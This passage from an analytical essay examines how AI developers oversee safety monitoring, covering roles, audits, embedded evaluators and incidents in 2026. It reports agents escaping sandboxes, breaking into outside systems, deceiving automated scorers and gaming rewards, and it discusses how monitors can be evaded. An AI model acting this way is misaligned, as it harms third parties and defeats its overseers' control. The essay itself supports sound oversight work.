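The lead in that example could only advise, whereas the person in the equivalent post at Anthropic helps make the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

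The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, see the report after those two have approved it. Their own approval is needed only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers are creating anyway. In other cases, the board could presumably still step in, since it can replace the chief executive.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI says the group then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). This structure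 may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing another version of the framework.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the risk assessment | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides on a release | Chief executive and RSO | Company leadership |
| Can hold up a release from above | Board and trust, in cases that need their approval | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
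| Outside check | Roughly yearly review of procedure, and external review of some Risk Reports | External evaluations "when available and feasible" |

Anthropic's RSO approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives complaints that somebody has broken it. This makes the RSO partly a monitor and partly someone who needs monitoring. Anthropic limits the problem by naming at least one other executive, outside the RSO's reporting line, who can receive complaints. If a complaint concerns the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients. The board also gets quarterly updates on complaints, including unfounded ones.

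Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Each may rely on the others to read it closely, but any employee who knows the underlying results can notice if a number is missing.

AI developers use other software for much of the monitoring of their internal AI agents. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Its policy does not specify which team reads the resulting alerts or whom that team reports to.

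*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework as bringing external evaluations into its risk assessments "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when to involve outsiders. The paper does not name Google DeepMind among the developers that have promised to host outside evaluators.

### What the symbols stand for in practice

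The cost of a check, c, now includes running monitors as well as an analyst's time. Running the most capable monitors on everything internal agents do is very expensive, as Charnock and colleagues explain, so developers often use cheap monitors broadly and save the better ones for riskier work. Containing agents is expensive too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. When a safety team asks for such a pause, the cost to its colleagues is far larger than the cost of its own work. If the alarm turns out to be false, that cost to colleagues is the f of the earlier sections.

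Automatic monitors make it easy to read transcripts, but staff still have to review what they flag. Charnock and colleagues cite claims by OpenAI that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic and by Anthropic that its monitors catch more than 80% of bad behaviour. Suppose a developer achieved both figures and its staff opened half of the flags. Then 0.999 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, of violations would reach a person. If staff opened a tenth of the flags, about 8% would. In the running example, engineers start skipping tests when the chance of getting caught falls below 20%, so staff would need to open about a quarter of the flags to prevent this.

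Even when monitoring is automated, the people who read the alerts can still review them carelessly. This review stage is also the least well tested. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated how well its pipeline summarises flags or how well people review them. Developers generally don't disclose what share of agent activity they monitor, and high coverage of one kind of traffic can hide a gap in another.

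The clearest real example of r, the reward for a catch, is a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic runs one and aims for its own testers to become better at finding these workarounds than all the participants combined. A board could learn a lot from that comparison because it doesn't depend on the safety team's account of its effort. Anthropic promises employees who report that a colleague broke the policy protection from retaliation, but no reward. That protection matters a great deal to someone who has already found a violation, but it gives employees little incentive to look for one.

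Owning shares in the company complicates a safety analyst's incentive to report problems. Suppose an analyst owns shares worth $2 million and expects a delayed release to lower the company's value by 0.5%. A report that causes the delay costs the analyst $10,000. If staying silent carries a 1% chance of a scandal that halves the company's value, silence also costs the analyst $10,000 on average. The shares could therefore encourage either reporting or silence, but the analyst's financial stake doesn't include harm to people outside the company.

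Anthropic's policy bars outside organisations that review its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation, but not to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or the internal experts who write the reports. Such a rule would be hard to impose on staff at a company that pays people partly in shares, though the board could pay the most senior safety staff in cash.

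Safety team leads can also lose their teams. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, less than a year after announcing it. This does not show that the company was punishing anyone for a finding. But a lead who has seen a team disbanded will more easily believe that a blunt report could reduce their future influence, and that belief is enough to change what they write.

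Anthropic promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns about the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

In the model, the audit rate, a, is the share of runs that somebody re-examines, and it is easy to overstate. Anthropic's roughly yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could read every company document without re-examining a single run, which would leave a at zero. If the safety team faces no other audit, engineers in the running example would keep skipping half their tests. The reviewer also has to work out which rules applied when, because five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026.

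An outside review of a Risk Report's substance is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research, a threshold that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar", and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. The trust, as the upper tier, can therefore request a review without the consent of the people it oversees. But reviewers work from the report, so the trust would have to ask for more than a review if it wanted anyone to repeat the tests.

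The hardest parameter to find is L, the team's penalty for a violation it missed. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when someone has broken its policy, but a team can follow every procedure and still miss a violation. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" after its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. The safety team shares in such losses only if the board makes it, and a board that does so after a disaster will be tempted to punish whoever was on duty. It would be fairer to judge the team by whether it catches planted violations, which the board could do without waiting for a disaster.

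### The case for internal audit

Anthropic says it regularly reviews how it carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't specify who does this or whether they report to the board. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that an internal audit unit should do such work. The unit would look for ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and act as a contact for whistle-blowers.

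Internal audit offers whistle-blowers an alternative to management and the press. A whistle-blower who goes to management may be reporting to the people responsible, and one who goes to the press may harm the company more than intended. Internal audit can also check a tip by looking at the logs.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. Well-run companies are probably more likely to have good internal audit, so these associations don't establish how much internal audit would help an AI developer. He also names three limits: audits add friction, managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. In the model, these correspond to a higher cost of doing business, collusion in the top tier and an imperfect audit. Even a moderate loss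 of accuracy can make auditing unprofitable, as shown in the earlier sections.

Gomez and colleagues go through the choices a developer would have to make, starting with what to audit. Auditors can test the models, the systems around them or the way the company makes decisions. Tests of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest, need scarce specialists and can hold up releases. They also repeat much of a safety team's work, so they are the most likely of the three to replace it.

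Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and cause the least trouble, so there is good reason to worry that an audit unit will drift towards them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix vulnerabilities it knew about. An audit of logging, access controls and monitoring falls between the other two kinds in cost. It is also the best place to plant test violations, because the auditor can send a harmless one through the live system and see who responds.

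The second choice is who does the auditing. Employees know the company and can work with its secrets on its secure machines, but outsiders may not trust a company's audit of itself. If the auditors come from the safety team, they may also be judging controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs the client to hire it again and may hope to sell the client other services.

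Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This can protect secrets but also weaken the check. In one outside review of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewer relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Such a reviewer can judge the reasoning but has to trust the safety team for the facts. It would be better for the outsider to choose which cases to re-examine and for the internal auditor to open them.

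An audit unit decides both how often to revise its plan and how often to examine each area. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing the plan every quarter. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years.

Predictability matters as much as frequency. Suppose an audit unit covers a third of a developer's areas each year and re-examines every run in them. If it works through the areas in a fixed order, engineers know in which years theirs will be audited. In the running example, they then skip half their tests in two years out of three and none in the audited year, an average of 33%. If the unit instead picks the areas at random after the year ends, every run has a one-in-three chance of an audit, which is above the 20% needed to deter every engineer,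 so violations fall to zero.

Choosing areas by lottery takes few extra resources, but it helps much less when the audit budget is small. If the unit re-examines only 21% of runs in the areas it picks, drawing lots reduces violations from 33% to 29%, because each run then has just a 7% chance of an audit.

The remaining choice is what information auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between organisation charts and policies, internal reports, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. An auditor who gets only policies and reports can only check records, so the safety team will put its effort into records. An auditor with access to logs can re-examine cases, and one with access to live monitoring can plant test cases.

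Developers can protect technical material by giving auditors different levels of access, by providing a clean room (a closed environment that nothing leaves), or by limiting how long and how fast auditors can query a system. Speed limits need care because they also limit the share of runs an auditor can check. If an auditor can open 30 logs a month and the safety team handles 3,000 runs in that time, the auditor can check at most 1% of them.

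### Duties in law and voluntary pledges

Governments have started to build an upper tier of their own. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign and document responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to give the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can still choose who does the assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the code, and OpenAI (2026) says the document also explains how the company meets California's law.

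California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026, which Charnock and colleagues also list among the new requirements, obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it goes further in one respect by providing for an outside assessment of the controls themselves.

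Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, who would have desks in its offices, company laptops, ongoing access and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea without committing their companies to anything.

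| Duty or pledge | Main kind of check | Likely effect on the safety team |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Left to the company | Depends on whom the company appoints |
| EU code, outside model evaluations | Re-checks models | Could replace some of the team's own tests |
| California's SB 53 | Records that the developer writes | Little crowding out, but more reporting |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit of compliance, probably from records | More effort on what the auditor reads |
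| White House accord | Second assessment of controls, method left open | Depends on the method |
| Embedded evaluators | Records, repeated checks or tests of monitors | Could raise or lower its effort |

The last column is my interpretation, based on the models. None of these measures has been in place long enough for anyone to measure its effect on the people inside these organizations.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it makes, but checking those summaries can fail to show how thorough the assessments were. A developer that assesses its internal agents thoroughly will have more to report and explain than one that barely assesses them. The duty still has some value, because the regulator can ask why a summary lacks detail. But the regulator would need technical staff to recognise the gaps, and it would have nothing to compare the summary with unless other developers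 reported in similar detail.

A developer can also make a compliance audit easier by promising less, if the audit's criteria include the developer's own framework. Anthropic's policy already separates its firm plans from more ambitious goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" and on which the company will grade its own progress. There are sensible reasons for this separation, since nobody can guarantee the result of research, but it means that a procedural auditor would examine only the firm plans.

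### Embedded evaluators

Embedded assessment is the only one of these measures that could put an outsider close enough to see effort. It is also the least settled, so its effect depends on terms that developers and evaluators have yet to agree on. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin by assessing how well the developer monitors its internal agents, whether its security controls can contain them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.

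For agent monitoring, evaluators would examine which activity the monitors cover, how reliably they flag harmful behaviour, and whether the flags reach someone in time to prevent harm. They could plant a violation by sending agent traffic through the live system to see if the monitors pick it up. Charnock and colleagues also suggest telling capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes (closed test environments) in which the company runs its agents, then measuring how long an escape goes unnoticed.

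The evaluators' choice of method could determine whether they help or hinder the safety team. In the running example, an auditor who re-examined runs led the team to check less, while one who planted enough violations led it to check every run. Evaluators who test the monitors should therefore make the team's own work more worthwhile. Those who read transcripts alongside the team may end up acting as extra team members whom the company doesn't pay.

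Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with more focused investigations after serious incidents. They point to other industries where inspectors are permanently on site. American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and keep a constant presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Meat producers may slaughter animals for human food only when a federal inspector is present.

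The pledges don't give evaluators the power that meat inspectors have, since a slaughterhouse can't operate without its inspector. Under these recommendations, an AI developer could release a model even if its evaluators objected. The evaluators could publish their objection and take it to the board, but the company would still make the decision.

Until continuous assessment is feasible, the timing of reviews affects what they can find. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed timetable prevents this but gives staff time to tidy up. Reviews triggered by events, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, depend on the developer to notice and disclose the event. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, avoid these problems but are harder to arrange, because the company has to vet people and prepare secure equipment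 beforehand. A developer could do that preparation once and let the evaluators choose the day.

The evaluators' incentives need as much thought as the safety team's. Charnock and colleagues say that developers should not make payments that depend on the findings, and that evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Both rules protect honesty, but in the three-tier game, an auditor who earns nothing for finding a problem has no reason to look for one. The solution in that game was a fixed programme of audits. Embedded evaluators need something similar, such as a set number of transcripts to re-examine and attacks to attempt each quarter.

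Publishing reports gives evaluators another reason to be thorough, because their reputations suffer if a serious failure they missed later comes to light. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts and why it declines the others.

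They also consider, without recommending it, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This would concede little, because readers who know about a review but never see the report will reasonably suspect the worst. A developer with a decent result therefore has good reason to publish it. The clause would do far more damage if the review itself were secret, because the absence of a report could then mean that no review had happened.

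Evaluators who work inside a developer for a long time can become too friendly with the people they assess. Rotation would help, but few organisations can do this work. As an alternative, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers based outside the developer periodically review their findings. If those coworkers also repeated a random sample of the tests, they would add the kind of check on which the other reforms in the Gujarat pollution scheme seemed to depend.

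I disagree with one of their recommendations, or at least with its order. They would send findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's RSO, and then to the board if the findings are serious or remain unresolved. They recognise that this employee may have a reason to play down difficult findings. When the findings concern monitoring that the RSO oversees, the RSO would be the first to read an assessment of their own work. The board could receive the same report on the same day and still leave the response to the RSO. This would take almost no extra effort and make it much harder to soften the findings before the board sees them.

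### What developers object to

Developers' most obvious worry is losing confidential information. An evaluator who sits among the engineers will learn things that would be valuable to a competitor, including some unrelated to the assessment. Employees may also tell the evaluator about concerns they have not raised with management. A developer sees these disclosures as a leak, but a board may consider them one of the best features of the arrangement.

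Other industries let inspectors in under restrictions. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them, and international nuclear inspectors keep to agreed points within a site. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they examined. An AI evaluator under a similar rule could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor within a month. Working on site can also be safer than the usual access over the internet, which requires the developer to trust the security of the evaluator's network.

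The second objection is delay, because engineers have to explain their systems and somebody has to supervise the visitors. Evaluators also have to spend a lot of time and money (k in the model). In the first embedded assessment, one person from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring. When METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated agents at OpenAI, they planned two days on site but spent six, and the AI tools they used for the analysis cost roughly $400,000.

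Evaluators can do some of this work without slowing a release by testing saved copies of a model while its training continues. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that in early trials, evaluators could write the tests and the developer could run them. That would be quick and would protect the developer's secrets, but the developer would be testing itself, so I would treat it as practice for an assessment rather than a substitute for one. Standard contracts and a single contact person inside the company would save time with less harm to the result.

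The strongest objection is legal exposure. Written findings can end up in court. A federal judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer whose lawyers fear this may prefer that nobody write down problems or look for them. The same fear extends to the safety team's own notes, so it could reduce checking at every tier.

Charnock and colleagues propose agreed procedures for handling such demands, including notice to the developer and requests for confidential treatment. They also accept that developers will have to bear most of the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging would give no assurance. They recommend that developers promise by contract not to sue evaluators over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without that promise, evaluators have their own reason to test less and soften their reports.

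Assessments are currently voluntary, so a developer that invites evaluators in may have to publish its failures while a competitor with worse monitoring publishes nothing and looks better. Requiring every large developer to undergo assessment would remove this disadvantage. It could also settle where evaluators should report a serious danger that a board refuses to address. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should eventually report it to a government body, but expect this route to be hard to establish as long as developers can decline to take part.

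## What the incidents and outside assessments of 2026 show

In March 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the test found previously unknown gaps. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

The Anthropic staff responsible for this monitoring didn't know about the gaps, so even a fully honest report from them couldn't have told the executives and the board. The test is useful evidence because it examined whether the monitoring worked, not just whether staff had followed a procedure. But one person tested part of one company's system, so the result doesn't show how common such gaps are. It also doesn't show whether the staff missed them through lack of effort or because people struggle to see flaws in what they have built.

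METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a wider pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on 16 March. Within four months, agents at two of those companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The warnings OpenAI had

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models as agents in a sandbox to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. It turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped through an internal server that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw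 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's staff and security tools had noticed related activity more than six weeks earlier. The table follows the account that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | It describes no response |
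| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | It rebuilt the server, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the rebuilt server | It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests |

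Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the victim reported it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated them on agents that write code for its staff and did not run them on these tests. The monitors would have had plenty to find, because the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the software that scored them.

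At least two groups of staff had seen part of the problem by the end of June. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI doesn't say whether its board's Safety and Security Committee heard about any of the warnings. The committee did oversee the review that followed, as OpenAI (2026) said when it disclosed the incident.

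OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident in detail and improving its methods for finding such behaviour. An alert also isn't enough to stop a run. In June, people investigated a tool's alert and found the source, but the run continued.

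A new rule for responders could therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the responders in June had thought there was a 10% chance of serious trouble, they would have let the run continue under the earlier values of r = 2 for a correct report and f = 1 for a false alarm, because acting is worthwhile only when the chance is above a third. Under the new rule, a 10% chance is enough for them to pause the run. The rule also protects responders from resentful colleagues, as does a rule that makes a safety lead report every failure.

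### Six days on site at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings from three visits to the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Most were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer, often because their assigned task was impossible.

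The investigators had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Random sampling of this kind is a good way for an auditor to test whether a company has handed over complete records.

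They couldn't run the internal model that had caused most of the trouble, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They had to request data from OpenAI's systems instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they could state whether the removals mattered. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where the text noted it.

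The scope was a bigger limitation for anyone interested in the safety team. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards had worked, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but about the agents and the data. So their review audits the AI agents in detail but contains very little about the people whose job was to monitor them. METR's test at Anthropic was much smaller but came closer to auditing the middle tier.

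### Breaches that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The models had been trying to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular, a contractor, supplied the test environment, and Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the open connection until the review, so nobody overseeing them could have known. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions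 either.

Both companies could have verified the connection before the tests, watched the runs live or read more of the records afterwards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests finished.

A sample can easily miss something this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,501. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic hasn't published what share of the runs it sampled. Sampling one of these runs would have helped only if the reviewing software was set to check for real-world access.

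Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the end of the next day. The check must therefore have taken fairly little work per run, so a high cost c doesn't easily explain why nobody had done it before. More likely, nobody had thought it necessary, or it was nobody's job.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to verify their sandboxes before every test, confirm that the tasks are solvable and monitor the runs continuously. At the end of August, it was planning an independent review with METR.

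Anthropic had been expanding its monitoring of internal coding agents before July, but says this work left out tests, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had the same gap. Both companies monitored the agents that worked on their own code more closely than the agents they had told to carry out attacks.

### Why the checks failed

An agent can go unstopped because of lazy monitoring, free-riding, withheld reports or honest mistakes. The next table lists evidence that could distinguish these causes.

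| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy monitoring | Staff closed alerts without opening the logs | Anthropic says reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, but not how long they spent on them |
| Free-riding | Staff knew a check was needed and left it to a sandbox or contractor | Anthropic admits relying on one layer and describes a misunderstanding with Irregular |
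| Withheld reports | Someone recognised a problem and kept it from the people above | OpenAI says a team saw warning signs in May, but not whom it told |
| Error or missing coverage | Staff looked and misjudged the case, or nobody had the job of looking | OpenAI describes the June decision, and both companies describe gaps in coverage |

The best candidate for an example of lazy monitoring comes from Anthropic's training environments, the tasks its models practise on. Automated monitors flagged environments where a model could earn rewards by cheating, and a person then judged each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training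 for longer.

This resembles the running example, with the people who build environments as the engineers and the reviewers as the safety team. But an overworked reviewer and a lazy one can make the same mistake. It would help to know how long reviewers spent on each flag and how many bad flags they upheld. Overworked reviewers should uphold some bad flags as well as dismiss good ones. If nearly all their mistakes are dismissals, they may be trying to avoid holding up colleagues, or they may have come to expect false alarms after months of them. Anthropic has published neither figure. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and expects reviewers to work more closely with the people who build the environments, who know them best but also have the most to gain from a dismissal.

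The responders at OpenAI in June investigated the alert and traced it to the right test, so they were not lazy. They may have misunderstood the danger, or understood it and been reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work. Their notes from that day could show which. It would also help to know how often on-call staff had stopped a run before, and what happened to those who did.

Relying on sandboxes was free-riding in a loose sense. People presumably watched these tests less closely because they expected the sandbox to contain any trouble, which was a reasonable division of labour if somebody was checking the sandbox. It was free-riding in the strict sense only if staff knew that a check was needed and left it to others. With Irregular, each company may have believed that the other had closed the connection. The contract and the messages about the setup would show who had agreed to verify that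 it was closed.

Anthropic later searched its own tests and found no cases of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. Free-riding on the contractor would be a more convincing explanation if Anthropic had been careless only with the contractor's sandboxes. Errors in both places are weak evidence that it checked configurations too little in general, though it hasn't published enough detail to compare them.

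The first tier is partly at fault, because the people who prepared OpenAI's tests gave agents tasks they couldn't complete. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Confirming that a task is solvable is much like the engineer's safety test in the running example, a tedious job that seems to matter little when someone skips it. It isn't public whether anyone at OpenAI was responsible for confirming that the tasks were solvable, or for checking that a colleague had done so.

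The evidence that anyone withheld reports is the weakest. Information about the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it, but that can happen without anyone concealing it. OpenAI says new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The team that saw the board in May may have considered it a curiosity, or may have reported it to someone who did. Only the team's messages, or interviews with its members, could rule out a decision to keep quiet.

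On the present evidence, missing coverage and too much trust in sandboxes explain most of what went wrong, and a misjudgement in June made it worse. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed a model that hacked a real system during testing. When several companies have the same kind of accident, the cause is more likely to be a mistaken assumption across the industry than a few careless employees. But the companies also share incentives. The people who decide what to monitor may leave out an area because monitoring it is expensive and nobody will be blamed for the gap. To test this, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had proposed monitoring these tests earlier and, if so, why the company declined.

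Most of the published evidence comes from the companies themselves, which would rather admit a mistake than a cover-up. They deserve credit for disclosing so much, including errors that nobody outside could have found, but outsiders can't confirm the companies' explanations from this evidence. METR has proposed what investigators should be able to do after such incidents, including, according to The Decoder, searching training data for similar behaviour and removing parts of the data to see how the model changes. These methods could explain why an agent misbehaved, but investigators would also need alert histories, staffing records, budgets and private interviews to explain why nobody stopped it.

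### AI monitors and the people who read their alerts

AI systems already do the first part of the middle tier's work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reconstructs a typical arrangement from public documents. One system flags suspicious activity, further filters discard some of the flags, another system summarises the rest, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. This arrangement describes a generic developer and may not match any one company exactly.

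Suppose a developer has 100,000 agent sessions, of which 100 contain a violation. Its AI monitor catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. That makes 1,079 flags, of which 80 are real. If staff open 200 of the flags at random, they will find about 15 violations.

The screening makes human review much more worthwhile. Without it, one in 1,000 sessions a person checks would contain a violation, so at c = 1 they would need a reward of 1,000 per catch to break even. Among flagged sessions, 7.4% contain a violation, so a reward of 13.5 is enough. Reviewers should also be less likely to miss violations, because they see them more often.

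But people who read only flags see the monitor's false alarms and not its misses. In this example, 20 violations are among the 98,921 sessions that the monitor passed. If staff opened 200 of those sessions at random, they would have a 4% chance of finding a violation. The developer can measure the misses with much less work by planting violations.

Monitoring can also be too slow. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that work quickly. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and, 29 minutes later, shared the company's live credentials on their message board. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity, and responders may take another 30 to decide what to do. Under these targets, responders could have stopped the July attack only by acting on the days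 of preparation before it. Anthropic's new software blocks an escape attempt before it runs, so stopping it doesn't depend on a person reacting in time.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone who can expand the use of an AI system but nobody who can restrict it. Companies may have assigned that authority privately. OpenAI has since told responders that they can end an experiment, and says it is clarifying who decides on pauses and shutdowns more generally.

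### Which incentive results apply to AI monitors

Some results carry over from human monitors to AI ones, but the incentives often belong to different people.

**Lazy monitoring.** An automated monitor set to read every session keeps doing so even after months in which engineers and agents behave perfectly. This gives the developer a committed check rate, which a human team finds hard to sustain. The two-party equilibrium, in which checks fall when the penalty rises, doesn't apply to a monitor with fixed settings.

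The people who choose the monitoring settings can save computing power and avoid complaints about false alarms by covering fewer kinds of work, using a cheaper model or raising the threshold for a flag. A board that worries about lazy monitoring should therefore ask who can change these settings and when someone last did. At OpenAI, the reasoning monitors didn't check the tests because nobody had connected them.

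People may free-ride on an AI monitor, as the students in Berlin did on the robot that had inspected their circuit boards. A day without alerts is especially misleading, since the monitor may have found nothing or may not have covered the relevant work. Two monitors built on the same model will also tend to miss the same things, even if neither does less work.

**Penalties and deterrence.** The prospect of losing a bonus can deter an engineer, but an AI agent in a test has no bonus, and rewards affect its behaviour mainly through training. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for exploiting flaws in their environments, and that this behaviour grew more common during one training run. In the running example's terms, the agents received g and nobody imposed F.

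Adding a penalty could help, but it could also teach a model to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the monitoring software it uses in training so as not to encourage this. This danger differs from the penalty paradox because a larger penalty F could make violations harder to see even if the monitor keeps checking at the same rate.

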